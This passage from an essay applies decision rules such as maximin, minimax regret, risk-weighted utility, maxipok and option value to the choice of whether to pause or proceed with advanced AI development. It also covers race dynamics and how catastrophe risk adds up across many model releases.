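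The most direct fix is to choose whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, as Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, recommends. In the example, this means holding back when *p* is above 10%. But the chooser has to compare the two probabilities, and if *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, either option could be the riskier one. A chooser who follows the rule strictly would also give up a cure for every disease to lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. And because the rule isn't maximin, Rawls's argument doesn't support it.

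None of these repairs shows that holding back is safe. That depends on what could actually go wrong during a pause.

### A rival who keeps going

The most serious danger is that a less careful rival builds the system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does, but the eventual chance is 10% if neither country rushes.

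If a country expects its rival to rush, it can reduce the danger from 60% to 50% by rushing to get there first. If it expects the rival to go slowly, rushing raises the danger from 10% to 50%. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to go slowly as long as the other does. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a country that assumes its rival will race can bring about the race.

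The figures of 50% and 60% depend on your country being the more careful one. The rival may believe the same about itself, and you can't both be right. Carlsmith also accepts that a government may rush regardless of what others do if it doesn't believe in the danger.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a pause would be in a country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses may still win, and then does so safely. Each country's expected utility is

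P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]

where *s* is the country's own safety level and *s*′ is its rival's, both equal to 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. A safe win is worth 1. *W* measures how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely, and *C* is the cost of catastrophe, which falls on both countries. Another number, *σ*, measures uncertainty about the technology. When it is higher, racing does less to improve a country's chance of winning.

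For two equally capable countries, the model's formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing is less bad (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

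In the first row, both countries race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If one country is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up.

Under the assumptions in the first row, the model also shows that a country pausing alone removes less than a fifth of the risk. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both countries race, about 12% if only one does, and zero if both pause.

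Governments act on how bad they believe extinction would be, so the model doesn't guarantee that they will pause, even though extinction could easily be more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues think these beliefs are shifting, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government's estimate has passed the ninefold threshold. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the research for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even if both sides would benefit.

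Several simplifications favour a pause. The model has only two countries, nobody cheats, and pausing carries no danger of its own. Roussel and colleagues expect that more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

A country that proceeds because it fears its rival also has to count the geopolitical risks of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China might start a preventive war before the United States achieved superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that adversaries may be more likely to take extreme preventive action if American AI looks threatening enough, even if the shift in power they fear isn't technically possible.

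### Other dangers during the wait

A successful superintelligence might help people prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so waiting for it leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. Natural disasters matter much less because, as Bostrom points out, humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, and most of the danger this century comes from human activity.

Carlsmith puts the existential risk from everything except AI at about 0.1% a year, rounding up from Toby Ord's estimate of about 6% over a century. At that rate, the risk over a century is about 9.5%, so the running example's 10% chance of catastrophe under holding back roughly matches the risk over a 100-year ban. The risk over a ten-year delay is about 1%, which raises the threshold only from 40% to 40.6%.

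Even if safe superintelligence removed every other existential risk, a year's delay would reduce the total risk if it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years, even after counting deaths from ordinary causes, though perhaps not for decades. Once research has made most of the progress it can, further waiting may add more danger than it removes, so he objects to standards that demand something close to proof of safety.

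The 0.1% figure is a rough judgement, and it could rise during a pause. Existing AI systems might help more people make biological weapons before governments have built defences. But Carlsmith doubts that superintelligence would end the other dangers at once, and if it didn't, waiting would do less harm.

A permanent ban on advanced AI might itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which includes "permanent stagnation", where humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had. But people in a stagnant world could still live decent lives, govern themselves and pursue what they value. Such a world hasn't suffered an existential catastrophe on the Rawlsian definition that Porter and Gibbons use, and most people would find it far easier to accept than extinction. So although the possibility of stagnation is a strong reason to think a ban may give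 up a lot, it only weakly supports the claim that the ban's worst outcome is intolerable.

### Pauses that make things worse

Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could increase the danger from AI. If a moratorium exempts national security, research may move into military projects with less public oversight. If a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse another one when they need it. If training stops but chips and algorithms keep improving, developers may make a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends, and society will have had no time to adapt to the systems in between.

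To show how fast this could happen, Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because fewer people would be working with less computing power, or AI systems that do research might speed it up.

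Governments can find large data centres fairly easily, but detecting secret work on algorithms might require surveillance that is itself frightening. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if a single country enforced it through military dominance. At worst, the enforcers could establish a permanent tyranny, which many people would find nearly as unacceptable as extinction.

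An international pause may also be hard to end. A developer that wants permission to continue must show inspectors why its system is safe, which may mean revealing how the system works. A company can submit such secrets to a domestic regulator, but the United States would be much less willing to show them to an international body that might pass them to China. If no country will share enough information to prove a system safe, a delay until a standard is met could turn into a permanent ban.

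### The doomed climber

A different objection is that safety work could make the eventual catastrophe worse. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, makes this argument with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her may mean she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

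The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (In a footnote, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the results to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

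It follows that people shouldn't take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle for supporters of AI safety, who must say which premise they reject. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject the first premise because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that each step towards perfect reliability is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Other critics would accept that failure is coming and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles, but they concede that some measures could be worthwhile, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but also give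 her something to grab as she fell.

The argument requires failure to remain likely despite safety measures, though not certain. Suppose that an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a late one 100. If safety measures only postpone the failure, they make the harm ten times worse. If they have a better than 90% chance of preventing it, the expected harm is below 10 and they are worth taking. The general obstacles that Cappelen and colleagues describe don't establish whether AI safety measures meet that threshold.

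The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving only the village makes the first successful attack larger, but still saves 2,000 lives. They agree that saving the village is right, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. An early failure might frighten people into preventing the next one. This has some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the incidents of 2026. But if development soon resumed after an early failure, refusing safety measures would only add a smaller disaster to the larger one.

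This argument applies to a delay that ends when developers meet an unreliable standard, because passing it could encourage them to build much more powerful systems that then fail. This supports Carlsmith's preference for standards that developers must meet again at each new level of capability, instead of a single pause after which everyone treats the problem as solved. The argument doesn't apply to holding back as such, because someone who keeps the climber on the ground doesn't need to give her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues even mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

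### Acting alone and acting together

A single company or country can't guarantee a tolerable outcome by holding back, because a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. So Rawls's third condition fails, and the maximin argument fails with it. The decision depends on things that maximin ignores, such as how careful the rivals are and whether they would follow its example.

A developer with a clear lead can do better by slowing down and using the extra time for safety work. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks any lead is currently only a few months. A company could also refuse to build a dangerous system because it believes it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else will. This moral limit on its own conduct doesn't depend on comparing worst outcomes.

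States acting together can do much more, because an agreement that included every leading developer would remove the danger from rivals. Such an agreement is easier to enforce because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few companies. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a system able to end the world.

Even then, a strict maximin chooser would be indifferent between pausing and proceeding, because a nuclear war could happen during the pause. The third condition can hold only if the chooser ignores dangers common to both options and compares the risks each one adds. On Carlsmith's figures, a five-year delay adds at most about 0.5% to the risk from causes other than AI. That is less than 1%, the low end of the range for proceeding, provided the agreement holds and nobody abuses the power to enforce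 it. A century-long ban could add as much as about 10%, and it would leave decades in which someone could cheat or seize control of the enforcement system. The condition therefore nearly holds for a joint delay of a few years, but it is doubtful for a permanent ban.

States may not always be able to choose a joint delay. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes" now, so that governments can slow development if the evidence shows they need to.

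## Rules to use when the conditions are only partly met

Rawls's conditions only partly fit the choice about AI. The evidence puts the probability of catastrophe between about 1% and 50%, a permanent ban would mean giving up a great deal, and even a joint delay carries some danger. Rawls offered no rule for cases like this, but decision theorists have proposed several that are more cautious than expected utility and less strict than maximin. These rules need different inputs, such as a degree of pessimism or a range of probabilities, and what they recommend for AI often depends on those inputs.

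The examples below use the first decision table. Proceeding is worth 100 if humans can control advanced AI and 0 if they cannot, and holding back is worth 60 either way. Someone who maximizes expected utility proceeds when the probability of catastrophe is below 40%.

### Hurwicz's weighted average

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed that a chooser without probabilities should consider the best outcome of each option as well as the worst. If *w* is the weight on the worst outcome, then

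value = *w* × worst outcome + (1 − *w*) × best outcome

The rule is maximin when *w* is 1 and maximax, which compares options only by their best outcomes, when *w* is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the weight as the chooser's level of optimism or pessimism. In the AI table, proceeding is worth 100(1 − *w*), so the chooser proceeds if *w* is below 0.4. If holding back is worth 95, the limit falls to 0.05.

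These limits match the expected-utility thresholds because the table has only two states, but *w* describes the chooser's temperament, not a probability, so evidence about AI can't correct it. Two officials with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 would reach opposite decisions, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by investigating.

The rule also ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose development could go 100 different ways. One plan ends in catastrophe only in the first, and another in the first 99. The first plan is never worse than the second and is usually far better, but Hurwicz's rule ranks them equally because both have a best outcome of 100 and a worst outcome of 0.

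Critics can find a fault like this in every rule that doesn't use probabilities. In "Games Against Nature" (1954), the mathematician John Milnor listed ten properties that seem reasonable for such a rule and proved that no rule has them all. Treating all states as equally likely fails because the ranking can change when someone splits one state into two. Maximin fails because its ranking can change when the same amount is added to every option's outcome in one state. If unrelated good fortune added 70 to both outcomes in the state where humans cannot control AI, the worst outcome of proceeding would rise from 0 to 70, and a maximin chooser would switch to proceeding. A defender of maximin can accept this switch, since an outcome worth 70 is no longer a catastrophe. Milnor's proof therefore doesn't establish which rule is best, but it shows which properties a person gives up by adopting each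 one.

### Minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a chooser gets and the most they could have got in the same state of the world. Under minimax regret, the chooser takes the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Savage suggested this rule for decisions too large for his own theory.

| Option | Regret if humans can control advanced AI | Regret if they cannot | Largest regret |
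|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Hold back | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The chooser holds back. But if holding back is worth only 40, its largest regret rises to 60 and the largest regret from proceeding falls to 40, so the chooser proceeds. The decision changes when holding back is worth 50. Unlike maximin, the rule depends on how much people give up for safety.

The rule can also use a range of probabilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* applies it to a doctor who must either watch a patient or treat them aggressively. The doctor knows only a range for the probability that the patient is ill. Watching has a good result if the patient is healthy and a bad one if they are ill, while treatment has the same moderate result either way, so the problem has the same structure as the AI table. A doctor who minimises the largest regret treats the patient if the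 midpoint of the range is above the expected-utility threshold.

For AI, the midpoint of a range from 1% to 50% is 25.5%, which is below 40%, so the chooser proceeds. If the true probability is 50%, proceeding loses 10 compared with holding back, since it is worth 50 and holding back is worth 60. If the true probability is 1%, holding back loses 39 compared with proceeding. The ends of the range are a matter of judgement, and the choice here depends on them. If the top of the range were 80%, the midpoint would be 40.5% and the chooser would hold back.

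Milnor's comparison shows the main weakness of minimax regret, which is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others, even if nobody would choose the new one. In the case where holding back is worth 40, the chooser proceeds. Suppose somebody then proposes dismantling most of the world's computing industry, which would be worth 30 if humans could have controlled AI and 70 if they could not. The largest regret is now 70 for proceeding, 60 for holding back and 70 for dismantling, so the chooser holds back. Officials who used the rule would have to decide which extreme proposals to include in the table, and campaigners on either side would have a reason to add some.

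In the same paper, a chooser can give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it as a possibility. This works sensibly with regret. If *m* is the weight on the state where humans cannot control AI, and the other state has a weight of 1, the largest weighted regret from proceeding is 60*m*, so the chooser holds back only if *m* is above two-thirds. Weighting can go badly wrong with maximin, because when all the outcomes are positive numbers, multiplying one by a small weight makes it look worse. A far-fetched state can then become the worst case because the chooser doubts it.

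### The worst probability in the range

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a foundation for maxmin expected utility, which is the second step of Stewart's procedure used on its own. Under this rule, the chooser takes the option whose lowest expected utility across the credible range is highest.

If the probability of catastrophe lies between 5% and 50%, the lowest expected utility of proceeding is 50, and the chooser holds back. If it lies between 1% and 30%, the lowest expected utility is 70, and the chooser proceeds. Only the upper end of the range matters in this example, and the chooser holds back whenever that end is above 40%. With a range from 1% to 50%, a chooser following this rule holds back, while one following minimax regret proceeds.

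The rule avoids the ties that arise under maximin. When holding back has its own 10% chance of catastrophe, both options have a worst outcome of 0, but the lowest expected utility is 54 for holding back and 50 for the alternative, so the chooser still holds back. The rule can also explain the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. Whichever colour wins, the urn with unknown contents might hold no balls of that colour, so a person who plans for the worst probability prefers the urn with known contents both times.

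Many people find the rule too pessimistic. With a range from 1% to 50%, the chooser acts on 50% even if most of the evidence points to a much lower figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy that averages an option's expected utility at the chooser's best estimate with its lowest expected utility, giving more weight to the best estimate the more the chooser trusts it. Suppose the best estimate is 10%, which makes proceeding worth 90. If *c* is the chooser's confidence in that estimate, from 0 to 1, proceeding is worth

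90*c* + 50(1 − *c*) = 50 + 40*c*

This is more than 60 when *c* is above one quarter, so even a fairly unreliable estimate can outweigh the worst probability in the range.

Another remedy is to leave out estimates that are too poorly supported. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that the chooser set a standard of reliability and apply the rule only to the probabilities that meet it. For AI, the chooser would have to explain which forecasts count. The AI safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%, and at 95% proceeding is worth only 5. One extreme forecast could therefore determine the policy unless the chooser had grounds to exclude it.

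### Caution toward known probabilities

A person may also want to be cautious about a gamble whose odds are known. Buchak gives the example of choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10% chance, success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99% chance, and failure at either is worth 0. Music school has the higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99, but many sensible people would choose law because they have only one life.

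Under Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, the chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. For an option with two outcomes, where *P* is the probability of the better one,

value = worst outcome + *r*(*P*) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

If *r*(*P*) is *P*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *P*², which gives the worse half of the possibilities three-quarters of the weight. Music school is then worth 0.1 and law school 0.98.

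In the AI table, *P* is 1 − *p*. With the squared weighting, proceeding is worth 100(1 − *p*)², which is more than 60 when *p* is below about 22.5%. The weighting lowers the threshold from 40% without any change in how people estimate the danger or value the outcomes.

Buchak thinks people can reasonably differ a good deal in how cautious they are, but only within limits. She tentatively puts the upper limit on caution near giving the worse half of the possibilities five times as much weight as the better half, which is close to a weighting of *P*^2.5. Maximin exceeds this limit because it gives the better outcomes no weight.

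| Weighting | Threshold if holding back is worth 60 | Threshold if holding back is worth 95 |
|---|---|---|
| *P* (expected utility) | 40% | 5% |
| *P*² | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| *P*^2.5 | 18.5% | 2.0% |

Even someone close to Buchak's limit would proceed at a known probability of 15% if holding back were worth 60. In this table, raising the value of holding back from 60 to 95 moves the threshold much further than the most extreme reasonable caution does.

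Harsanyi and Arrow thought that utilities already reflect how much people mind risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with an example of two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but wants to be sure of getting one. Both would take one cup over a coin flip between none and two, but only the first gets less from the second cup. A theorist who can use only expected utility has to describe the other drinker, falsely, as enjoying the second cup less.

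Buchak also argues that people who choose for others, without knowing how much risk those others would accept, should assume the greatest caution that is reasonable. For example, a driver whose rear seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late. Buchak applies this to climate policy, where future people bear most of the danger and nobody can ask them what they would accept. The argument fits AI developers too, since most of the people they may endanger have had no say. It is weaker where waiting also kills people, because a passenger who needed to reach a hospital could reasonably object to the delay. Buchak admits to having no explanation of why caution should be the default.

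The usual objection to risk-weighted utility is that it can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose that *p* is 20%, and that there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will prove technically impossible, in which case life is worth 60 whatever anyone decides. Before finding out, a chooser with the squared weighting values the plan to hold back at 60. The plan to proceed if possible gives a 10% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 60 and a 40% chance of 100, which comes to 0.9² × 60 + 0.4² × 40, or 55, so the chooser plans to hold back. If AI then proves possible, proceeding is worth 0.8² × 100, or 64, so the chooser proceeds after all. A government that made policy this way might announce a restriction and drop it as soon as it applied. An expected-utility chooser would plan to proceed if possible and would follow that plan.

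Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that a rule giving the worst outcome infinite weight puts that outcome first, as maximin does, but still prefers a smaller chance of it to a larger one. This helps a developer choose between two dangerous plans, which maximin cannot do. With one of the weightings Easwaran lists, and a 10% chance of catastrophe from holding back, proceeding is better when *p* is below about 25%. If holding back were perfectly safe, the chooser would refuse to proceed if there were any risk of catastrophe, so Harsanyi's complaint about the passenger who will never fly still applies.

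### Two reasons for caution

Maxmin expected utility and risk-weighted utility can both lead a person to act cautiously, but for different reasons. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which is pessimism about unknown probabilities, from risk avoidance, which is caution that can apply even when the probabilities are known.

Pessimism about an unknown probability and squared weighting can both lead someone to hold back, but they can lead to different choices once the probability is known. Suppose two people, one using each rule, hold back while the evidence allows a probability of catastrophe anywhere from 1% to 50%, and evaluators then establish that it is exactly 30%. The pessimist now values proceeding at 70 and proceeds, while the person who uses squared weighting values it at 49 and still holds back.

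Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to people who support precaution. This seems right for AI, since people who fear a catastrophe mostly care about what would happen to its victims, and a precise figure of 30% would not reassure them. Risk avoidance would also remain a reason for precaution as evaluators narrow the range of probabilities, which weakens arguments based on pessimism. But risk-weighted utility requires a single probability, so a person who has only a range must combine it with another rule, for instance by applying the squared weighting at the top of the range.

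### Rules with a floor

Some people want to maximise the average result as long as no result falls below a decent minimum. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found strong support for this rule in experiments they described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). They taught groups of five students about four ways to distribute income: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average above a guaranteed floor, and maximising the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. Each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer then assigned the members to income classes at random and paid them accordingly, so the students chose without knowing which class they would be in.

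About three-quarters of the groups chose to maximise average income with a floor under the lowest income, and almost none chose to maximise the lowest income itself. The students wanted protection from a bad result, but once they had it, they wanted higher incomes.

Sunstein takes this as indirect support for a similar approach to precaution. In the AI table, a floor of 50 rules out proceeding, whose worst outcome is 0. This rule and maximin lead to different choices if developers find a safer way to proceed that is worth 100 if humans can control AI and 55 if they cannot. A maximin chooser still holds back, because that guarantees 60. With a floor of 50, both options are acceptable, so the chooser compares their expected utilities and proceeds whenever *p* is below about 89%.

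The experiments are weaker evidence about dangers to a whole society. The students were dividing modest payments, and nobody could be ruined. One member's bad luck didn't hurt the others, whereas an AI catastrophe would put everyone below the floor together. The experimenters could also guarantee the floor, which no government can do when both options carry some chance of extinction. A usable floor rule for AI would have to limit the chance of falling below the floor. If the limit were 1%, the chooser would proceed at a probability of 0.9%, when proceeding is worth 99.1, but not at 1.1%, when it is worth 98.9. Buchak notes that under principles with thresholds generally, a tiny difference in the facts can produce a very different policy.

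### Maxipok and the value of surviving futures

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, the chooser takes the option most likely to avoid an existential catastrophe. Bostrom meant the rule for people trying to do good impartially. If holding back is perfectly safe, someone following the rule holds back whenever *p* is above zero.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi object to maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine a future in which terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make every later period of civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, but if a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it.

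They divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean acting and not acting. The world government gains 1 through the first part and loses 5 through the second. For AI, holding back rather than proceeding gains 100*p* through the first part and loses 40 through the second, so it is better only when *p* is above 40%. Maxipok leaves out the loss of 40.

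That omission would do little harm if every future that avoided catastrophe were about equally good. Bostrom suggested that this might be roughly true, because a good enough civilisation might improve until it was close to the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care. They also expect different groups to control different shares of the future's resources, so the total value could fall almost anywhere between the extremes. They think AI may let whoever holds power this century make their institutions permanent.

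This objection works against maxipok as a strict rule. It matters less for a delay that gives up 5 than for a ban that gives up 40, and it also counts against proceeding in ways that would give a small group permanent power. A commenter on the shorter version, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, raises a more practical difficulty. People disagree about whether stopping AI or pressing ahead with alignment would reduce existential risk, and until they know, they can't use the rule to choose between them.

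### Waiting for information

Someone who maximizes expected utility can also have good reason to wait. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), Arrow and the economist Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is irreversible, but if people preserve the land, they can still develop it later, when they know more about its value. Preserving it therefore has an extra benefit, now usually called option value, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Comparing the two choices using only present information leaves this benefit out.

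The AI example shows how large this benefit can be. Suppose that *p* is 30%, so proceeding now is worth 70 and never building is worth 60. A third option is to wait while researchers try to find out whether humans can control advanced AI. If they find out, people proceed late in the good case, for 95, and never build in the bad case, for 60. That is worth 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60, or 84.5. If the research fails, people still face a 30% risk, and their best choice is to proceed late, for 0.7 × 95, or 66.5. When *k* is the chance that the research succeeds, waiting is worth

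66.5 + 18*k*

This is more than 70 when *k* is above about 19%, so a one-in-five chance of a clear answer justifies the delay, even without pessimism or special concern for the worst case.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a fuller model of this reasoning. A planner who is indifferent to risk decides when each sector of the economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. The planner adopts it in a sector when

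yearly gain from adopting > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × long-run loss

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives given that one will happen, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The long-run loss includes the damage as well as the output the old technology would have produced.

In the main example, *μ*, the planner's probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%. A disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average if one is coming, and half the sectors can't switch back. If no disaster happens, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, by the model's formula. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up, reaching every sector in about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year.

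In the model, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows at 3.8%. Adoption is surprisingly slow because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its distant benefits are so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Private companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

The model makes a stronger case for gradual adoption than for any particular timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the numbers are hugely uncertain. The disasters they have in mind include disinformation and mass unemployment, after which society continues and some sectors recover. Their planner also learns about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors use the technology.

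*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) changes that last assumption by considering regulators who learn about harms only by watching people use AI. In that case, faster adoption brings both the benefits and the evidence of harm sooner. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, it is hard to judge AI's effects on education or misinformation without releasing it.

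This is a strong reply for harms that people can notice and repair, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to use the lesson. A developer could act on both arguments by releasing systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe, learning from them, and waiting before building anything much stronger. The case for waiting also depends on delay being the reversible choice. People who die during the delay permanently lose their chance of a cure, and a ban has no option value if nobody can lift it when the evidence improves.

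### Choosing among the rules

Sunstein's two questions are how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes and what people lose by avoiding it. The answers also help a person decide how much the choice of rule matters. He compares an option with outcomes of 10 and −5 to one with outcomes of 15 and −6, with unknown probabilities. Someone following maximin takes the first because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein thinks that is sensible if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if people would hardly notice it and 15 is much better than 10. If the worst outcomes are about equally bad and one option has a far better best outcome, he thinks even maximax can be reasonable.

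For AI, the answer to the first question is that extinction is far worse than anything likely to follow from a short, well-run delay. The answer to the second depends on the form of holding back. The next table compares proceeding with two forms, using the range from 1% to 50% for rules that need one. A delay until developers meet a reliable standard is worth 95 if humans can control advanced AI and 60 if they cannot. Never building it is worth 60 in either case.

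| Rule | Never building | Delay until a reliable standard is met |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Hold back | Hold back |
| Hurwicz | Hold back if the worst case gets over 40% of the weight | Hold back if it gets over about 8% |
| Minimax regret | Proceed | Hold back |
| Maxmin expected utility | Hold back | Hold back |
| Risk-weighted utility, squared | Hold back if *p* is above 22.5% | Hold back if *p* is above about 4% |
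| Floor of 50 | Hold back | Hold back |
| Maxipok | Hold back | Hold back |
| Expected utility | Hold back if *p* is above 40% | Hold back if *p* is above about 8% |

The rules disagree about never building, so anyone who supports a permanent ban has to defend a particular rule as well as a view of the danger. They come much closer to agreeing about the delay, which gives up at most 5. Rejecting the delay under expected utility requires confidence that the danger is below about 8%, which the present evidence does not justify. The agreement holds only if the standard is reliable and rivals also wait.

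To answer Sunstein's questions, officials need to know roughly how much better or worse each outcome is, not just how the outcomes rank. When the worst case is terrible and avoiding it would also mean giving up a great deal, Sunstein thinks no simple rule is defensible and someone has to make a judgement. He considers strong protective measures reasonable if the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

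## Setting the scope, the tolerable risk and the burden of proof

To turn the kind of judgement Sunstein calls for into a limit that companies can follow and inspectors can check, officials have to decide which activities to count together, how high a probability of AI catastrophe to accept, and who must show that the risk from those activities stays below that level. People who agree about the evidence can still support opposite policies if they disagree about any of these decisions.

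### Counting releases together

A precautionary principle applies once a possible harm is serious enough and likely enough. In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) points out that such risks usually build up over many decisions. If people apply the principle to one decision at a time, the risk from each may fall below the threshold, so they never take precautions. Thoma concludes that the principle works only if it constrains a whole series of decisions.

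Vredenburgh applies this to AI. Each slightly more advanced system adds very little to the probability of extinction and brings real benefits in medicine and public services. Someone who considers that system alone will therefore release it, while someone who considers all such systems together will probably hold back. The precautionary principle doesn't specify which approach is right, and no policy is justified under both.

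If each release has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which first exceeds 50% at 35 releases. Häggström makes the same point without exact figures. A company that accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and its rivals would accept it for their own models.

The next table shows what a 2% limit permits, depending on what it applies to. In this example, five developers release seven models each, 35 in all, and share any joint limit equally.

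| What the 2% limit covers | Risk allowed per release | Risk allowed per developer | Risk allowed worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 2% | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| One developer | 0.29% | 2% | 9.6% |
| The world programme | 0.058% | 0.40% | 2% |

If the limit applies to each release, every company can comply and human extinction can still be more likely than not. A limit on each developer is better, but the total risk still grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each create a 2% risk, the worldwide risk is 18%. Only a worldwide limit controls the worldwide risk, but someone would have to divide it among rival developers, and no institution has the authority to do that.

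These figures assume that the risk from each release is independent, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the standard way of training models always produces dangerous goals, and that the first release would be fatal if so. Surviving the first release would then show that the method was sound, and the total risk from all 35 releases would be 2%. The actual risk is probably between 2% and 50.7%. But a model may have dangerous goals and be too weak to act on them, so a run of safe releases is poor evidence about a much stronger successor. Developers who cite such a record as evidence of safety need to explain why it applies to the new model.

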